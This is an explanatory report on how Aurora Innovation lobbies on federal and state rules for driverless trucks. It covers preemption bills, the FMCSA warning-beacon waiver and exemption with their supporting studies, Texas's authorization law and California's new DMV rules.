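# Aurora Innovation's positions on federal and state regulation of autonomous vehicles

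## Who regulates driverless trucks in the United States, and how does Aurora try to influence the rules?

Aurora Innovation, founded in 2017 and based in Pittsburgh, develops driverless heavy trucks. It sells the Aurora Driver, an automated driving system (ADS), which is the hardware and software that do all of the driving while engaged. Aurora (2026) describes the product as a Level 4 system, one that drives without human help but only within set conditions, such as certain roads and weather. The company began driverless freight runs in Texas in April 2025, and all its commercial routes are in the Sun Belt. The news outlet TribLive put the fleet at about 10 trucks in 2025, with another 200 due in 2026. The trucks had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 440,000 by June, according to Paxton's *The State of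 Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Paxton also reports that Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped trucks. Roush, which produces the trucks, aimed to be making 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

Aurora wants one national set of rules for driverless trucks, defends Texas's light regulation, and has pressed California to lift its ban on heavy driverless trucks. It also argues that regulators should judge safety by a structured argument called a safety case. All of these positions depend on how the federal government and the states divide the job of regulating trucks.

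### Federal and state authority

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal rules for vehicle construction and performance. Manufacturers certify that their trucks meet federal safety standards, without needing NHTSA's approval before sale. NHTSA can later investigate defects, demand records and order recalls. It has the same powers over automated driving systems (ADS), as Jeff Farrah, chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), told the Senate Commerce Committee in *Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026). AVIA is a trade group to which Aurora belongs.

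The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets federal rules for how companies operate commercial trucks. Many of these rules concern the human driver, including limits on driving hours, drug testing, medical standards and the type of license required. States issue the licenses, register vehicles, write traffic laws and police the roads. A truck driving from Fort Worth to Phoenix is therefore subject to the same NHTSA and FMCSA rules for the whole trip, but its route takes it through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, which each have their own traffic laws.

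Aurora held in *Maintaining our lead* (2023) that federal regulations already allowed trucks to operate with nobody on board and that no restriction prevented a launch in Texas. The best support for this view is a 2018 interpretation by the US Department of Transportation, which read the federal trucking rules as not assuming that a driver is always human or that a human is on board. The rules on drug tests, working hours, commercial licenses and physical fitness do not apply to a truck that needs no human operator. NHTSA's vehicle standards also pose little difficulty for Aurora, because its trucks keep the cab, steering wheel and pedals of an ordinary truck.

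The 2018 interpretation is worth money to Aurora because federal rules stop a human driver after 11 hours at the wheel, while an Aurora truck can keep going. But an interpretation is weaker than a statute or regulation, and a later administration could replace it without asking Congress. Farrah asked senators to write it into law, along with an express right for Level 4 and Level 5 trucks to operate in interstate commerce without a human driver on board (Level 5 is automation with no limits on where it works). The industry evidently does not regard its present permission as secure. One federal trucking rule already causes a problem for driverless trucks, since it requires a driver to set out warning triangles around a stopped truck. Aurora has had to ask FMCSA for relief so that it can use flashing beacons instead.

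No federal statute deals specifically with automated driving. Members of Congress introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017 and again in 2021, but neither version became law. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a note from the law firm Sidley, describes the latest bill as the third version. Congress came close to passing a law in 2018, but Senate Democrats blocked a bill over privacy, safety and its effect on state law.

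This gap leaves room for the states. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, once NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not enforce a different standard for that same aspect. When Farrah testified in February 2026, NHTSA had no standard for how an ADS must drive, so there was little for state rules on the subject to conflict with. Farrah counted 26 states with statutes on deploying autonomous vehicles. Many of these statutes authorize Level 4 or 5 vehicles, require them to obey traffic law, and set rules for insurance and interactions with police. In spring 2026, TribLive found that state policies ranged from a near-ban in California to strong support in Texas, and that some states had yet to pass any rules. Pennsylvania, Aurora's home state, let certified companies run trucks with nobody on board, but no company was doing so.

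In February 2025, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told investors that a national standard would help with the "somewhat patchwork set of regulations" the company works under, Trucking Dive reported. Gerardo Interiano, the senior vice president of government affairs, made the same complaint to TribLive and stressed interstate trucking. The complaint is reasonable, because a long-haul truck loses much of its value if it has to stop at a state line. But regulation is only one reason Aurora stays in the Sun Belt. TribLive also cites mild weather and strong demand. Aurora told shareholders that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025, a problem a national law would not have solved. The company has since released software that it says can handle rain, fog and heavy wind.

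### Safety cases, disengagements and preemption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim that its truck can pull over safely after a tire blows out on a Texas interstate at night, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and records from the road. AVIA wants NHTSA to require every company that deploys an ADS commercially to prepare a safety case and provide it on request.

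A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during testing. The system or the safety driver, a trained person at the wheel, can make the switch. A takeover counts as one disengagement whether the safety driver acts because the truck is drifting toward a construction barrier or out of caution near a busy toll plaza.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. If a state required a human in the cab of every heavy truck, and Congress then passed a law letting Level 4 trucks carry interstate freight with nobody aboard, the state could no longer enforce its requirement against those trucks. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a House bill from July 2025, is meant to do this for Level 4 and 5 commercial trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped*.

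### How Aurora lobbies

Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project before co-founding Aurora, is the company's most prominent advocate. Interiano has worked there since 2019 and makes most of its arguments about legislation. Nat Beuse, a former US Department of Transportation official, led its safety work and supported its technical arguments.

In 2023 Urmson testified before the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. His written testimony described partnerships with two of the three largest truck makers, which together build about half of the trucks sold in the United States. Much of the appearance was about foreign competition, and Urmson called the American lead "fragile". Aurora's account of the hearing turns from that theme to its pending request to FMCSA about warning beacons, a much smaller matter. Aurora's advocacy typically combines a broad appeal to safety or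 national advantage with a request to change a specific rule.

Interiano (2026) followed the same pattern in *Driverless, not ruleless*, a January post timed to the drafting of the next surface transportation bill, the law that funds highways and comes up every five or six years. Interiano wrote that the industry had been "repeatedly asking for clear rules and strong oversight" and named two bills that would supply a national framework. Interiano also welcomed state legislatures' repeated rejection of what the post called anti-autonomous-vehicle proposals. Interiano wants federal oversight, and Aurora has resisted much of what states have offered.

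Other contacts are less public. Interiano told TribLive that Aurora had spoken with the staff of Chris Deluzio and Summer Lee, two Democratic House members from western Pennsylvania. Interiano also described Guy Reschenthaler, a Republican from the same region, as a champion of autonomous vehicles. Senator Dave McCormick toured an Aurora plant in Pittsburgh in February 2026. He was enthusiastic about the trucks but took no policy position, saying "I have a lot to learn".

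Aurora also pays for research that it can show lawmakers. In March 2026 it released a study it had commissioned from the consulting firm Steer. The study projected that by 2035 self-driving technology could prevent nearly 500 deaths a year and the industry could add up to $70 billion to the American economy. Aurora has an interest in these results, and they depend on how fast the trucks spread. Farrah's Senate testimony drew on two earlier Steer studies for its estimates of new jobs.

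Aurora's main formal request to the agencies has been the beacon application, which it filed with FMCSA jointly with Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July 2026 that the government had since opened a public docket for comment on new federal guidance for automated vehicles, covering remote assistance, safety management, dealings with emergency responders and what happens after a crash. The administration Aurora has been lobbying already shares much of its aim. The firm noted that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, in a letter to Congress that month, listed advancing safe autonomous vehicles among the department's top priorities for the highway bill.

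AVIA presents the same positions to Congress on behalf of the wider industry. Its 33 members include Waymo, Ford, General Motors, Uber, UPS and several direct competitors of Aurora in trucking, such as Kodiak and Waabi. In testimony that reflects Aurora's influence on the group's case, Farrah cited the company's introduction to safety cases, showed one of its trucks changing lanes for an emergency vehicle, and asked Congress to make permanent a beacon waiver that FMCSA had addressed to Aurora. AVIA also belongs to United for Autonomy, a coalition formed in November 2025 that includes business lobbies, the American Trucking Associations and groups representing blind and disabled people. The coalition gives Aurora allies whose interest in autonomous vehicles has little to do with freight.

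Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks AVIA helped create the patchwork of state laws it complains about. Koopman sees value in national rules, but told TribLive that the association seeks the most permissive law it can get in each state instead of working for consistency. He said anyone in the industry who complains about a patchwork "should look in the mirror". Farrah disputed this for AVIA, saying the industry supports state and federal policies that encourage safe deployment, but did not address Koopman's point about consistency. In the Senate testimony, Farrah praised the existing state statutes and hoped more states would pass them, so the association does pursue state laws while it asks for a federal one. It is harder to establish whether it always seeks the most permissive version, and Koopman gave TribLive no state-by-state evidence.

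In California, Aurora has mostly lobbied to stop bills. CalMatters' *Aurora Innovation*, a page in its database of the state legislature, shows the company opposing all six bills on which it lists a position: AB 316, AB 1777, AB 2286 and SB 915 from the 2023–24 session, and AB 33 and SB 1246 from 2025–26. AB 316 and AB 2286 would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Two lobbyists, Timothy Burr and Andrea Deveau, spoke for Aurora at eight hearings between March 2023 and June 2025. Aurora has also tried to persuade state officials outside the legislature. In May 2026, it gave the California Transportation Commission a slide presentation on how its trucks detect pedestrians at night and get through construction zones, with figures on truck deaths and insurance costs (Aurora, 2026).

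Federal disclosure filings give some idea of what Aurora spends on lobbying in Washington. Quiver Quantitative's *Lobbying Update* (2025) reported a filing of $150,000 for the first quarter of 2025, and Quiver Quantitative (2025) reported one of $130,000 for the second. Both filings covered a proposal for autonomous vehicle legislation, the coming highway bill, Aurora's commercial launch plans, the beacon application, transportation appropriations, and a national security rule on components for connected vehicles. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles such filings, attributes about $200,000 over four filings to the outside firm H&M Strategies, with the SELF DRIVE Act among the subjects. A second outside firm, CGCN Group (2026), reported $90,000 from Aurora for lobbying both houses of Congress, the Department of Transportation and the White House from April to June 2026 on "issues related to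 autonomous vehicles", without naming a bill.

These sums can't be added to get a total, because a company that files its own report has to include what it pays outside firms, and the same dollars could be counted twice. The filings are better evidence that Aurora has kept lobbying over time. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Aurora Innovations, Inc* lists earlier disclosures that name the 2017 SELF DRIVE Act and its Senate counterpart, the AV START Act. Two of the lobbyists on those disclosures, Ralph Hellmann and Nicole Mortier, also appear in the H&M Strategies filings.

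Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (February 2026) reported that autonomous vehicle companies in general were increasing their lobbying. In May, House lawmakers added a provision to the highway bill that would override state safety standards for driverless trucks. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026), a critical account from a left-wing magazine, ties the provision to months of industry lobbying. The timing is consistent with that account, but the lobbying disclosures list only sums, subjects and the offices contacted, which is too little to tell how much Aurora contributed to the provision.

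## What does Aurora want from the federal government, and what has it obtained?

Two congressional committees drafting a bill on self-driving cars asked companies for comments, and Aurora replied in September 2019. In the reply, reproduced in Aurora's *A letter to Congress* (2019), Urmson made two main requests. He wanted NHTSA to keep its primary authority over vehicle safety, ahead of the states, and he wanted Congress to widen the exemptions from federal vehicle standards so that each could cover more vehicles and last longer than two years.

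Urmson accepted that states should keep making rules on how companies test and deploy self-driving vehicles. He opposed state rules on their design, construction or performance, which he said would create an "unnavigable patchwork". On traffic law, he asked Congress only for guidance. For example, some places require drivers to use the bike lane for a right turn and others forbid it. Aurora wanted more uniformity but took no position on which rule was safer.

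By 2023, when Urmson testified to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Aurora was focused on trucks and specifically wanted relief from the warning triangle rule. Exemptions from vehicle standards mattered less to Aurora because its trucks keep an ordinary cab. In a January 2026 post, Interiano endorsed two bills, the AMERICA DRIVES Act and a new draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, and wrote that together they cover safety cases, a national repository of safety data, cybersecurity and a lasting solution for warning devices.

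All three appeal to American leadership and support federal authority over the vehicle itself, but what Aurora would leave to the states has changed. Interiano's post does not mention preemption, and comes closest with a phrase about "ensuring the flow of interstate commerce". But the AMERICA DRIVES Act would override state requirements for a human on board. Such a requirement is most naturally read as a rule about deployment, and Urmson said in 2019 that states should keep making those rules. Aurora could argue that the requirement concerns the performance of the driving system, but that argument appears in neither Urmson's letter nor Interiano's post. Aurora's commercial position has also changed, since in 2019 it had no driverless trucks to send across state lines.

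### The bills in Congress

Two earlier versions of the SELF DRIVE Act failed as separate bills, so the current highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is more likely to achieve Aurora's aims. Congress has to renew highway funding eventually, and a provision inside that bill doesn't need to win a vote by itself. The bill's provision overriding state safety standards for driverless trucks is similar in aim to the AMERICA DRIVES Act. Interiano's post came out months before the committee vote on the highway bill, so its praise applies to the two earlier bills.

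Aurora has received plenty of encouragement from Congress but no statute. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act in May 2026, but the full House had not voted on it by early November. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Transport Topics (2026) reported that the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee told a hearing early in the year that the time had come for a national framework.

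The case for preemption is strongest for long-haul freight, because a state that requires a human in the cab raises costs for out-of-state shippers, who can't vote there.

The case against preempting state rules now is that NHTSA still has no standard for how an ADS must drive. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups stressed the lack of performance standards for automated trucks when they opposed Aurora's first request about warning beacons. Without state rules, the main federal check on how a truck drives would be NHTSA's power to investigate and recall, which it mostly uses after something has gone wrong. Preemption that took effect together with a federal standard would largely meet this objection. AVIA's proposal that NHTSA require safety cases is meant to provide a check until then, and its value depends on whether anyone at NHTSA examines them.

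### The Transportation Department's plan

The U.S. Department of Transportation published its own plan, *America Leads* (2026), on September 3, 2026. The plan covers automated vehicles of all kinds for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. As Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, it creates no binding obligations. It mainly lists rules, research and guidance that the department has begun or intends to begin.

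A set of FMCSA rules for automated trucks matters most to Aurora. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* that the rules could amend the regulations on commercial licenses, driver qualifications, drug and alcohol testing, driving, vehicle parts, inspection and maintenance. Aurora now relies on DOT's 2018 interpretation for several of these subjects, and a regulation would give it a firmer legal basis.

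FMCSA has been slow to produce a rule for autonomous vehicles. It began asking for public comment in 2018 and published its most recent preliminary notice in 2023. *FMCSA's 2026 regulatory agenda* (Wolfe, 2026) listed the autonomous vehicle rules among those to watch in the second half of the year. The agency had scheduled a proposed rule for August but had not published it when the department released its strategy, in which Lockridge found no new date. In late October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) still described the department as working to update its regulations. After FMCSA publishes a proposal, it must still take comments before it can issue a final rule.

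NHTSA is at an earlier stage with a standard for automated driving. Its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a request for comment on how to assess these systems. The agency expects eventually to choose driving skills it can test objectively and repeatably, and to identify measures that predict and track safety. Holland & Knight reported that NHTSA's work on a national standard is supported by a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the standards body SAE. A pass-or-fail driving test would differ from the safety case that Aurora prefers, although a regulator could require both.

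The department has given Aurora little on preemption. Fischer reads the strategy as leaving the division of power between the federal government and the states unchanged. The department intends to encourage states to adopt more consistent rules and is funding work to make traffic laws machine-readable. These steps are close to what Urmson asked for in 2019 with his bike lane example, but well short of what the AMERICA DRIVES Act would do.

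Under the 1966 vehicle safety law, a NHTSA standard could still override some state rules without a new act of Congress. It is less clear whether a standard would override a state's requirement for a human in the cab, because the state could argue that this is a rule about operating trucks on its roads. A court might have to decide.

### The triangle rule and the first application

Aurora's clearest success in Washington concerns a much smaller matter, how a stopped truck warns other drivers. When a commercial truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard flashers and set out warning devices within ten minutes, usually three reflective triangles at set distances in front of and behind the truck. If the truck is within 500 feet of a curve or the top of a hill, the driver must adjust the placement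 of the devices to warn approaching traffic in time. A separate rule requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily, with few exceptions.

Aurora and Waymo asked for a five-year exemption from both rules, and FMCSA (2023) opened their request for public comment in March 2023. They proposed flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab, facing forward and backward. They wanted the exemption to cover "similarly situated companies" too, and to allow any arrangement of beacons that worked about as well.

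In December 2024, FMCSA denied the companies' exemption request in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). The agency had received 51 comments: 25 broadly in favor, 25 raising concerns and one neutral. The law allows an exemption only if it is likely to keep safety at least as high as the rule does. The companies relied on two studies from 2022 to meet that test.

### The two studies of 2022

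The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran one of the studies for Waymo. On a closed track, 48 people, half in daylight and half at night, came upon a truck stopped on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder just after a curve. The researchers compared how well drivers noticed and responded to the truck with beacons and with triangles. They concluded that participants preferred the beacons. But FMCSA noted that when asked which device better signaled a stopped truck, eight out of ten participants chose triangles. In daylight, all 12 drivers who came upon the truck with triangles after the curve detected and recognized it, compared with 9 of the 12 who came upon it with beacons.

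FMCSA called the beacons' performance at the curve "significantly worse", but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two devices worked equally well, all three misses would fall on the beacon side by chance about one time in nine. This doesn't support the application, though, because the companies had to show that the beacons were as good, and a test with 12 drivers in each group is too small to show that either.

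Aurora ran the other study itself, on Interstate 45 in Texas. It parked a truck on the right shoulder and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. The drivers did not know about the study. Aurora tested beacons and then triangles for eight minutes each, by day and by night, at four kinds of location (a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and just past the crest of a hill). The tests totaled about 64 minutes for each device. A similar share of drivers reacted to each device, at similar distances, and they moved over to a similar extent.

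Overall, the beacons drew 2.75% more responses than the triangles, but they did worse in five of the eight combinations of place and light. FMCSA used those five results to reject Aurora's claim that the beacons were equal or better. The agency again read too much into the numbers, since the differences were small and five out of eight is close to what chance would produce. The study was also better than Waymo's in one important respect, because it observed ordinary drivers at highway speed who did not know they were being measured.

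A more serious flaw is that neither study included a truck with no warning device. Drivers may have been reacting to the large truck on the shoulder with its hazard flashers on, which is already conspicuous. If so, beacons and triangles would produce similar results even if neither added anything in those conditions. We could then conclude nothing from the studies about the conditions in which a warning matters most, such as a blind bend, where a driver may reach a triangle well before seeing the truck.

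The agency also objected that the curves did not appear to be sharp, and that one of Aurora's was on a road with a 75 mph limit. Neither report described the weather. In both studies a person seems to have switched on the flashers and beacons, so there was no evidence that an automated truck would do this promptly by itself. Nobody had tested whether a tall trailer could hide lights mounted on the cab. FMCSA's main objection was to the scope of the request, which covered unnamed companies using loosely described equipment anywhere in the country. It invited a new application with better defined beacons, and said it might view a request for named companies in particular places differently.

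### From lawsuit to exemption

Aurora sued in January 2025, the month the administration changed. CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks* lists the defendants as the Department of Transportation, FMCSA and the officials who then led them, Pete Buttigieg and Vincent White.

The company started its driverless service that spring without any relief from the rule. In Land Line's *Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation* (2025), a spokesperson said Aurora had "established effective processes for deploying warning devices" when a truck had to pull over. But Ariel Wolf, a lawyer at Venable who was pressing for the exemption, wrote in a 2025 email that Aurora and others "cannot scale the service without an exemption". Both statements can be true, because a company with a handful of trucks on one Texas highway can arrange for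 people to reach a stopped truck within ten minutes, but doing that for hundreds of trucks across several states would cost far more and might use up much of the saving from removing the driver.

FMCSA relented in October 2025 and granted a waiver, a form of relief that lasts up to three months. The waiver ran from October 10 to January 9, and FMCSA promised to reissue it unless Aurora broke the conditions or a safety problem emerged (FMCSA 2025). Aurora announced in *An Update on Warning Beacons* that it would drop its lawsuit. Other operators of Level 4 trucks could also use the waiver if they notified the agency, and Kodiak did so. Companies using it had to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on.

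The agency renewed the waiver three times, to April 9 (FMCSA, 2026), July 9 (FMCSA, 2026) and October 9 (FMCSA). This gave Aurora a full year of relief, three months at a time. That was enough to keep operating, but an awkward basis for selling hundreds of trucks to carriers.

Aurora meanwhile applied again for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the April notice that opened the application to comment, shows that Aurora described the beacons more precisely this time, tying their brightness to an engineering standard. The request still covered any operator of Level 4 trucks that notified the agency, with no limit on location. Aurora also suggested that FMCSA consider extending the exemption to ordinary trucks with human drivers. Aurora then had 109 heavy trucks and thought the number could reach the thousands within five years.

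The application relied on the same two studies, plus results from the first waiver period. Over those three months, 34 trucks covered more than 500,000 miles and had their beacons on for a total of nearly 10 hours. Aurora reported no faults, and no collisions involving a truck that was stopped with its beacons on. By mid-April FMCSA had received no crash reports from anyone using the waiver.

The relevant figure is the ten hours, less than 18 minutes per truck, rather than the 500,000 miles, because a beacon does nothing while the truck is moving. If stopped trucks using beacons were hit once every 3.3 hours on average, Aurora would have had about a 5% chance of getting through ten hours without a collision. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only rates worse than one collision every 3.3 hours, and nobody thought the beacons were anywhere near that dangerous.

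To show that the collision rate was below one in 10,000 hours, Aurora would need about 30,000 hours without a collision. A fleet of 3,400 trucks, stopping as often as the 34 did, would take seven and a half years to accumulate those hours, which is longer than the exemption lasts. Later waiver periods added to the total, but even 100 hours without a collision would only show that the rate was below one in 33 hours. Without a comparable rate for trucks that use triangles, no number of hours could show that beacons are as safe.

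The ten hours provide some evidence about whether the lights work, and could have provided more about whether drivers notice them. In 2022 Aurora used sensors on a parked truck to measure how passing drivers reacted, and ten hours of such measurements would have been about nine times what it collected on beacons then. The results that FMCSA described in April cover only faults and collisions.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their trucks, opposed the application. Like Aurora, it has an interest in the outcome, because its members would have to compete with driverless fleets. *Hundreds of truckers speak out against driverless truck exemption* (2026), in the association's magazine, Land Line, reported that hundreds of individual truckers had also written in against the application. According to Land Line, OOIDA argued that the research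 did not show beacons to be an adequate replacement for triangles, and told FMCSA not to grant exemptions "just to appease AV manufacturers". It also said, much as FMCSA had in 2024, that the evidence did not reflect the range of weather, light, traffic and roads that trucks meet.

This time FMCSA granted the exemption, which runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that autonomous trucking companies welcomed it. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) sets out the conditions. The beacons must flash both ways from specified points on the cab, meet a brightness requirement and have backup power. They must come on within five minutes, half the time a driver gets to place triangles. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous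 materials, and may operate under the exemption only on the kinds of road and in the conditions for which the company has validated them. Operators must file annual reports and tell FMCSA about certain crashes within five days.

These conditions deal with several of the objections from 2024. The equipment is now clearly specified, a single electrical fault should not put out the lights, and the agency will know who is using them. The conditions do not clearly address the objection about curves and hills. A driver can carry a triangle back around a bend, but a beacon stays on the cab, and making it brighter will not help drivers whose view of it is blocked. Other groups raised this problem again in 2026, along with the risk that a trailer could block the lights.

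According to Cruz, FMCSA answered that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new requirements, ensure at least the same level of safety. The agency added that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic with triangles. It had disregarded this benefit in 2024 because the first application covered trucks with no driver, or with one aboard only to test the beacons. The benefit matters more now that the exemption covers automated trucks with a person in the cab, and it also applies to any crew that would otherwise have to go out to a stranded truck. But it doesn't affect whether an approaching motorist will see the truck in time.

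The studies had not changed since the denial, and there was very little new road data. The tighter conditions explain part of the reversal, and the rest probably happened because the new administration was more willing to accept the remaining uncertainty. Aurora can now run trucks without warning triangles until October 2031. It will then need a renewal unless FMCSA or Congress has changed the rule.

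## Why has Aurora favored Texas's rules and fought California's ban on heavy driverless trucks?

Aurora has favored Texas's rules because they let the company decide when its trucks were ready to drive without a human. Until April 2026, California did not let Aurora test a heavy truck in automated mode, even with a safety driver at the wheel. The ban was worth fighting because California has the largest ports in North America, and Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix ends one state short of them.

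### The Texas launch under the 2017 law

Texas passed its law on automated vehicles in 2017. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which amended the law in 2025, shows the old wording next to the new. The 2017 law let a vehicle drive itself with no licensed human operator and treated the automated driving system (ADS) as licensed. The vehicle had to be insured, registered, equipped with a recording device, compliant with federal law and able to obey traffic law. State agencies and cities could not add their own rules, and companies did not have to apply for permission or show the state any evidence.

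Aurora started its driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 under this law, which did not require any Texas official to agree that the trucks were safe. At a hearing in June 2026, Urmson told California lawmakers that Aurora's safety case relied on millions of pieces of evidence, that independent experts had reviewed its safety processes, and that the company did not launch until it knew the trucks would be safe (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2026).

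Within weeks, Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat. Paccar, the manufacturer, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Urmson said the observer was not needed for safety and that the Aurora Driver would still do all the driving. No regulator required the change, and the 2017 law gave Texas agencies no power to require it.

In 2025 Texas lawmakers also considered House Bill 4402, which would have required a human operator, but it did not become law. Such a rule would remove most of the reason to buy an Aurora truck, since the carrier would still have to pay someone to ride in it. Aurora has opposed similar bills in California.

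### Texas adds an authorization

The same Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before they carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. The law took effect in September 2025, but the state could not enforce the authorization requirement until May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

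An applicant describes its vehicles and acknowledges in writing that each one meets a list of conditions, most of which come from the 2017 law. Each vehicle must also be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision, if its driving system fails. The applicant must certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan that tells emergency crews how to reach a support specialist, check whether the system is engaged and tow the truck. There is no fee. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it, and the authorization never expires. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

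Texas does not test whether the written statement is true. It requires no driving test, minimum mileage, or safety case. If two companies signed the same statement about stopping safely after a sensor fails, one after hundreds of trials and the other after a handful, Texas would have to authorize both.

The department's powers after approval are also limited. It can suspend an authorization immediately if the holder fails to keep its paperwork up to date, but if it decides a truck is unsafe and endangers the public, it must send the holder a notice with its evidence and allow a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The holder keeps its authorization if it certifies in time that the problem is fixed and includes an explanation.

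If the holder does not fix the problem, the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization. The holder then has 10 days to request a review, and the department has 10 days to complete it. The penalty takes effect only after that, so a truck the department has already judged dangerous could keep its authorization through the repair period and for up to 20 more days. The holder can then request a hearing before a separate state office, and if the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final determination, the authorization returns automatically.

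TxDMV may start this process only if a vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury, such as death, permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function, according to its handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Police can still stop a driverless truck and cite the company for a traffic violation.

Texas is therefore stricter than when Aurora launched, but it remains permissive in the way that matters most to the company, because the state cannot refuse a complete application over doubts about the technology. Cities still cannot regulate automated vehicles, and state agencies may not discriminate against them. Renée Gibson of AVIA told the California hearing that the association asks states to pass laws allowing its members to operate, because many states' laws assume a licensed human driver. Texas's Senate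 Bill 2807 expressly removes that assumption.

Aurora has needed an authorization to haul freight without drivers in Texas since May 28. TxDMV's guide to the program does not name the authorized operators, although police can look up any operator's status. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora was still adding Texas customers in August.

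### How California came to lift its ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates automated vehicles under a 2012 state law. Its earlier rules excluded heavy trucks. In 2019 it proposed opening testing to delivery vehicles under 10,000 pounds. Streetsblog California's *CA DMV Releases Proposed Regulations for Testing Autonomous Trucks on Public Roads* (2019) quotes the department's admission that some developers of automated trucks "have been forced to move their testing operations to other states." Heavy automated trucks remained banned. LAist reported that by 2025 California was the only state whose regulations explicitly prohibited them.

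In 2022 the industry wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a way to bring heavy driverless trucks to the state. Urmson told the 2026 hearing that the DMV had started looking at trucks about five years earlier. Aurora had since joined the agency's public information sessions, spoken at workshops and submitted several rounds of comments. It had also regularly briefed the DMV, the California Highway Patrol and members of the legislature.

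The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, and their allies in the legislature tried to pass a law requiring a human in the cab before the DMV could act. Newsom vetoed their first bill, AB 316, in 2023, saying the DMV already had the authority to write suitable rules. He vetoed a second, AB 2286, in September 2024. The ban on heavy driverless trucks remained, but the vetoes left the decision to the DMV, which was already preparing to allow them.

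The DMV had published a first draft weeks before the second veto (Lockridge, 2024, *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*). The agency left the required test mileage blank in that draft and asked the public to suggest a figure. It issued a formal proposal in April 2025 and revised it in December and January. The DMV adopted the final rules on April 28, 2026, and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026).

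Several revisions helped truck developers. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped a plan to make companies list every route they would use, after companies objected that such lists would be hard to maintain. The department also let companies describe the evidence behind a safety case without submitting all of it. It replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of system failures; Aurora had criticized the disengagement reports in a letter to the DMV in February 2020. The department attributes these changes to "stakeholders" or commenters in general, so it is hard to tell how much Aurora's comments contributed.

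### What California now requires

California requires a company to obtain three permits in order, first for testing with a safety driver, then for driverless testing, and finally for deployment, which covers commercial service. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 500,000 automated miles with a safety driver before a heavy truck can move to driverless testing. Up to 400,000 of those miles can be driven in other states if the company reports on them as it must for miles driven in California. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 500,000 miles, all driverless, before deployment, with at least 100,000 of them in California. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, puts the total at one million miles, including 200,000 in the state.

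These distances are modest for a company of Aurora's size. In its first three months under the federal beacon waiver, 34 of its trucks drove more than 500,000 miles. At that pace, they could drive 100,000 miles in under three weeks. A developer with five trucks, each driving as much as Aurora's, would need about 20 months to drive 500,000.

It is less clear how much of Aurora's existing Texas record will count. The rules require out-of-state miles to come from comparable roads and conditions, and call for a summary of testing over the year before the application. They also describe the required miles as driven under a California testing permit, which Aurora did not have for heavy trucks until August 2026. If the DMV reads that literally, Aurora's earlier Texas miles would not count toward the minimum, though they could still support its safety case.

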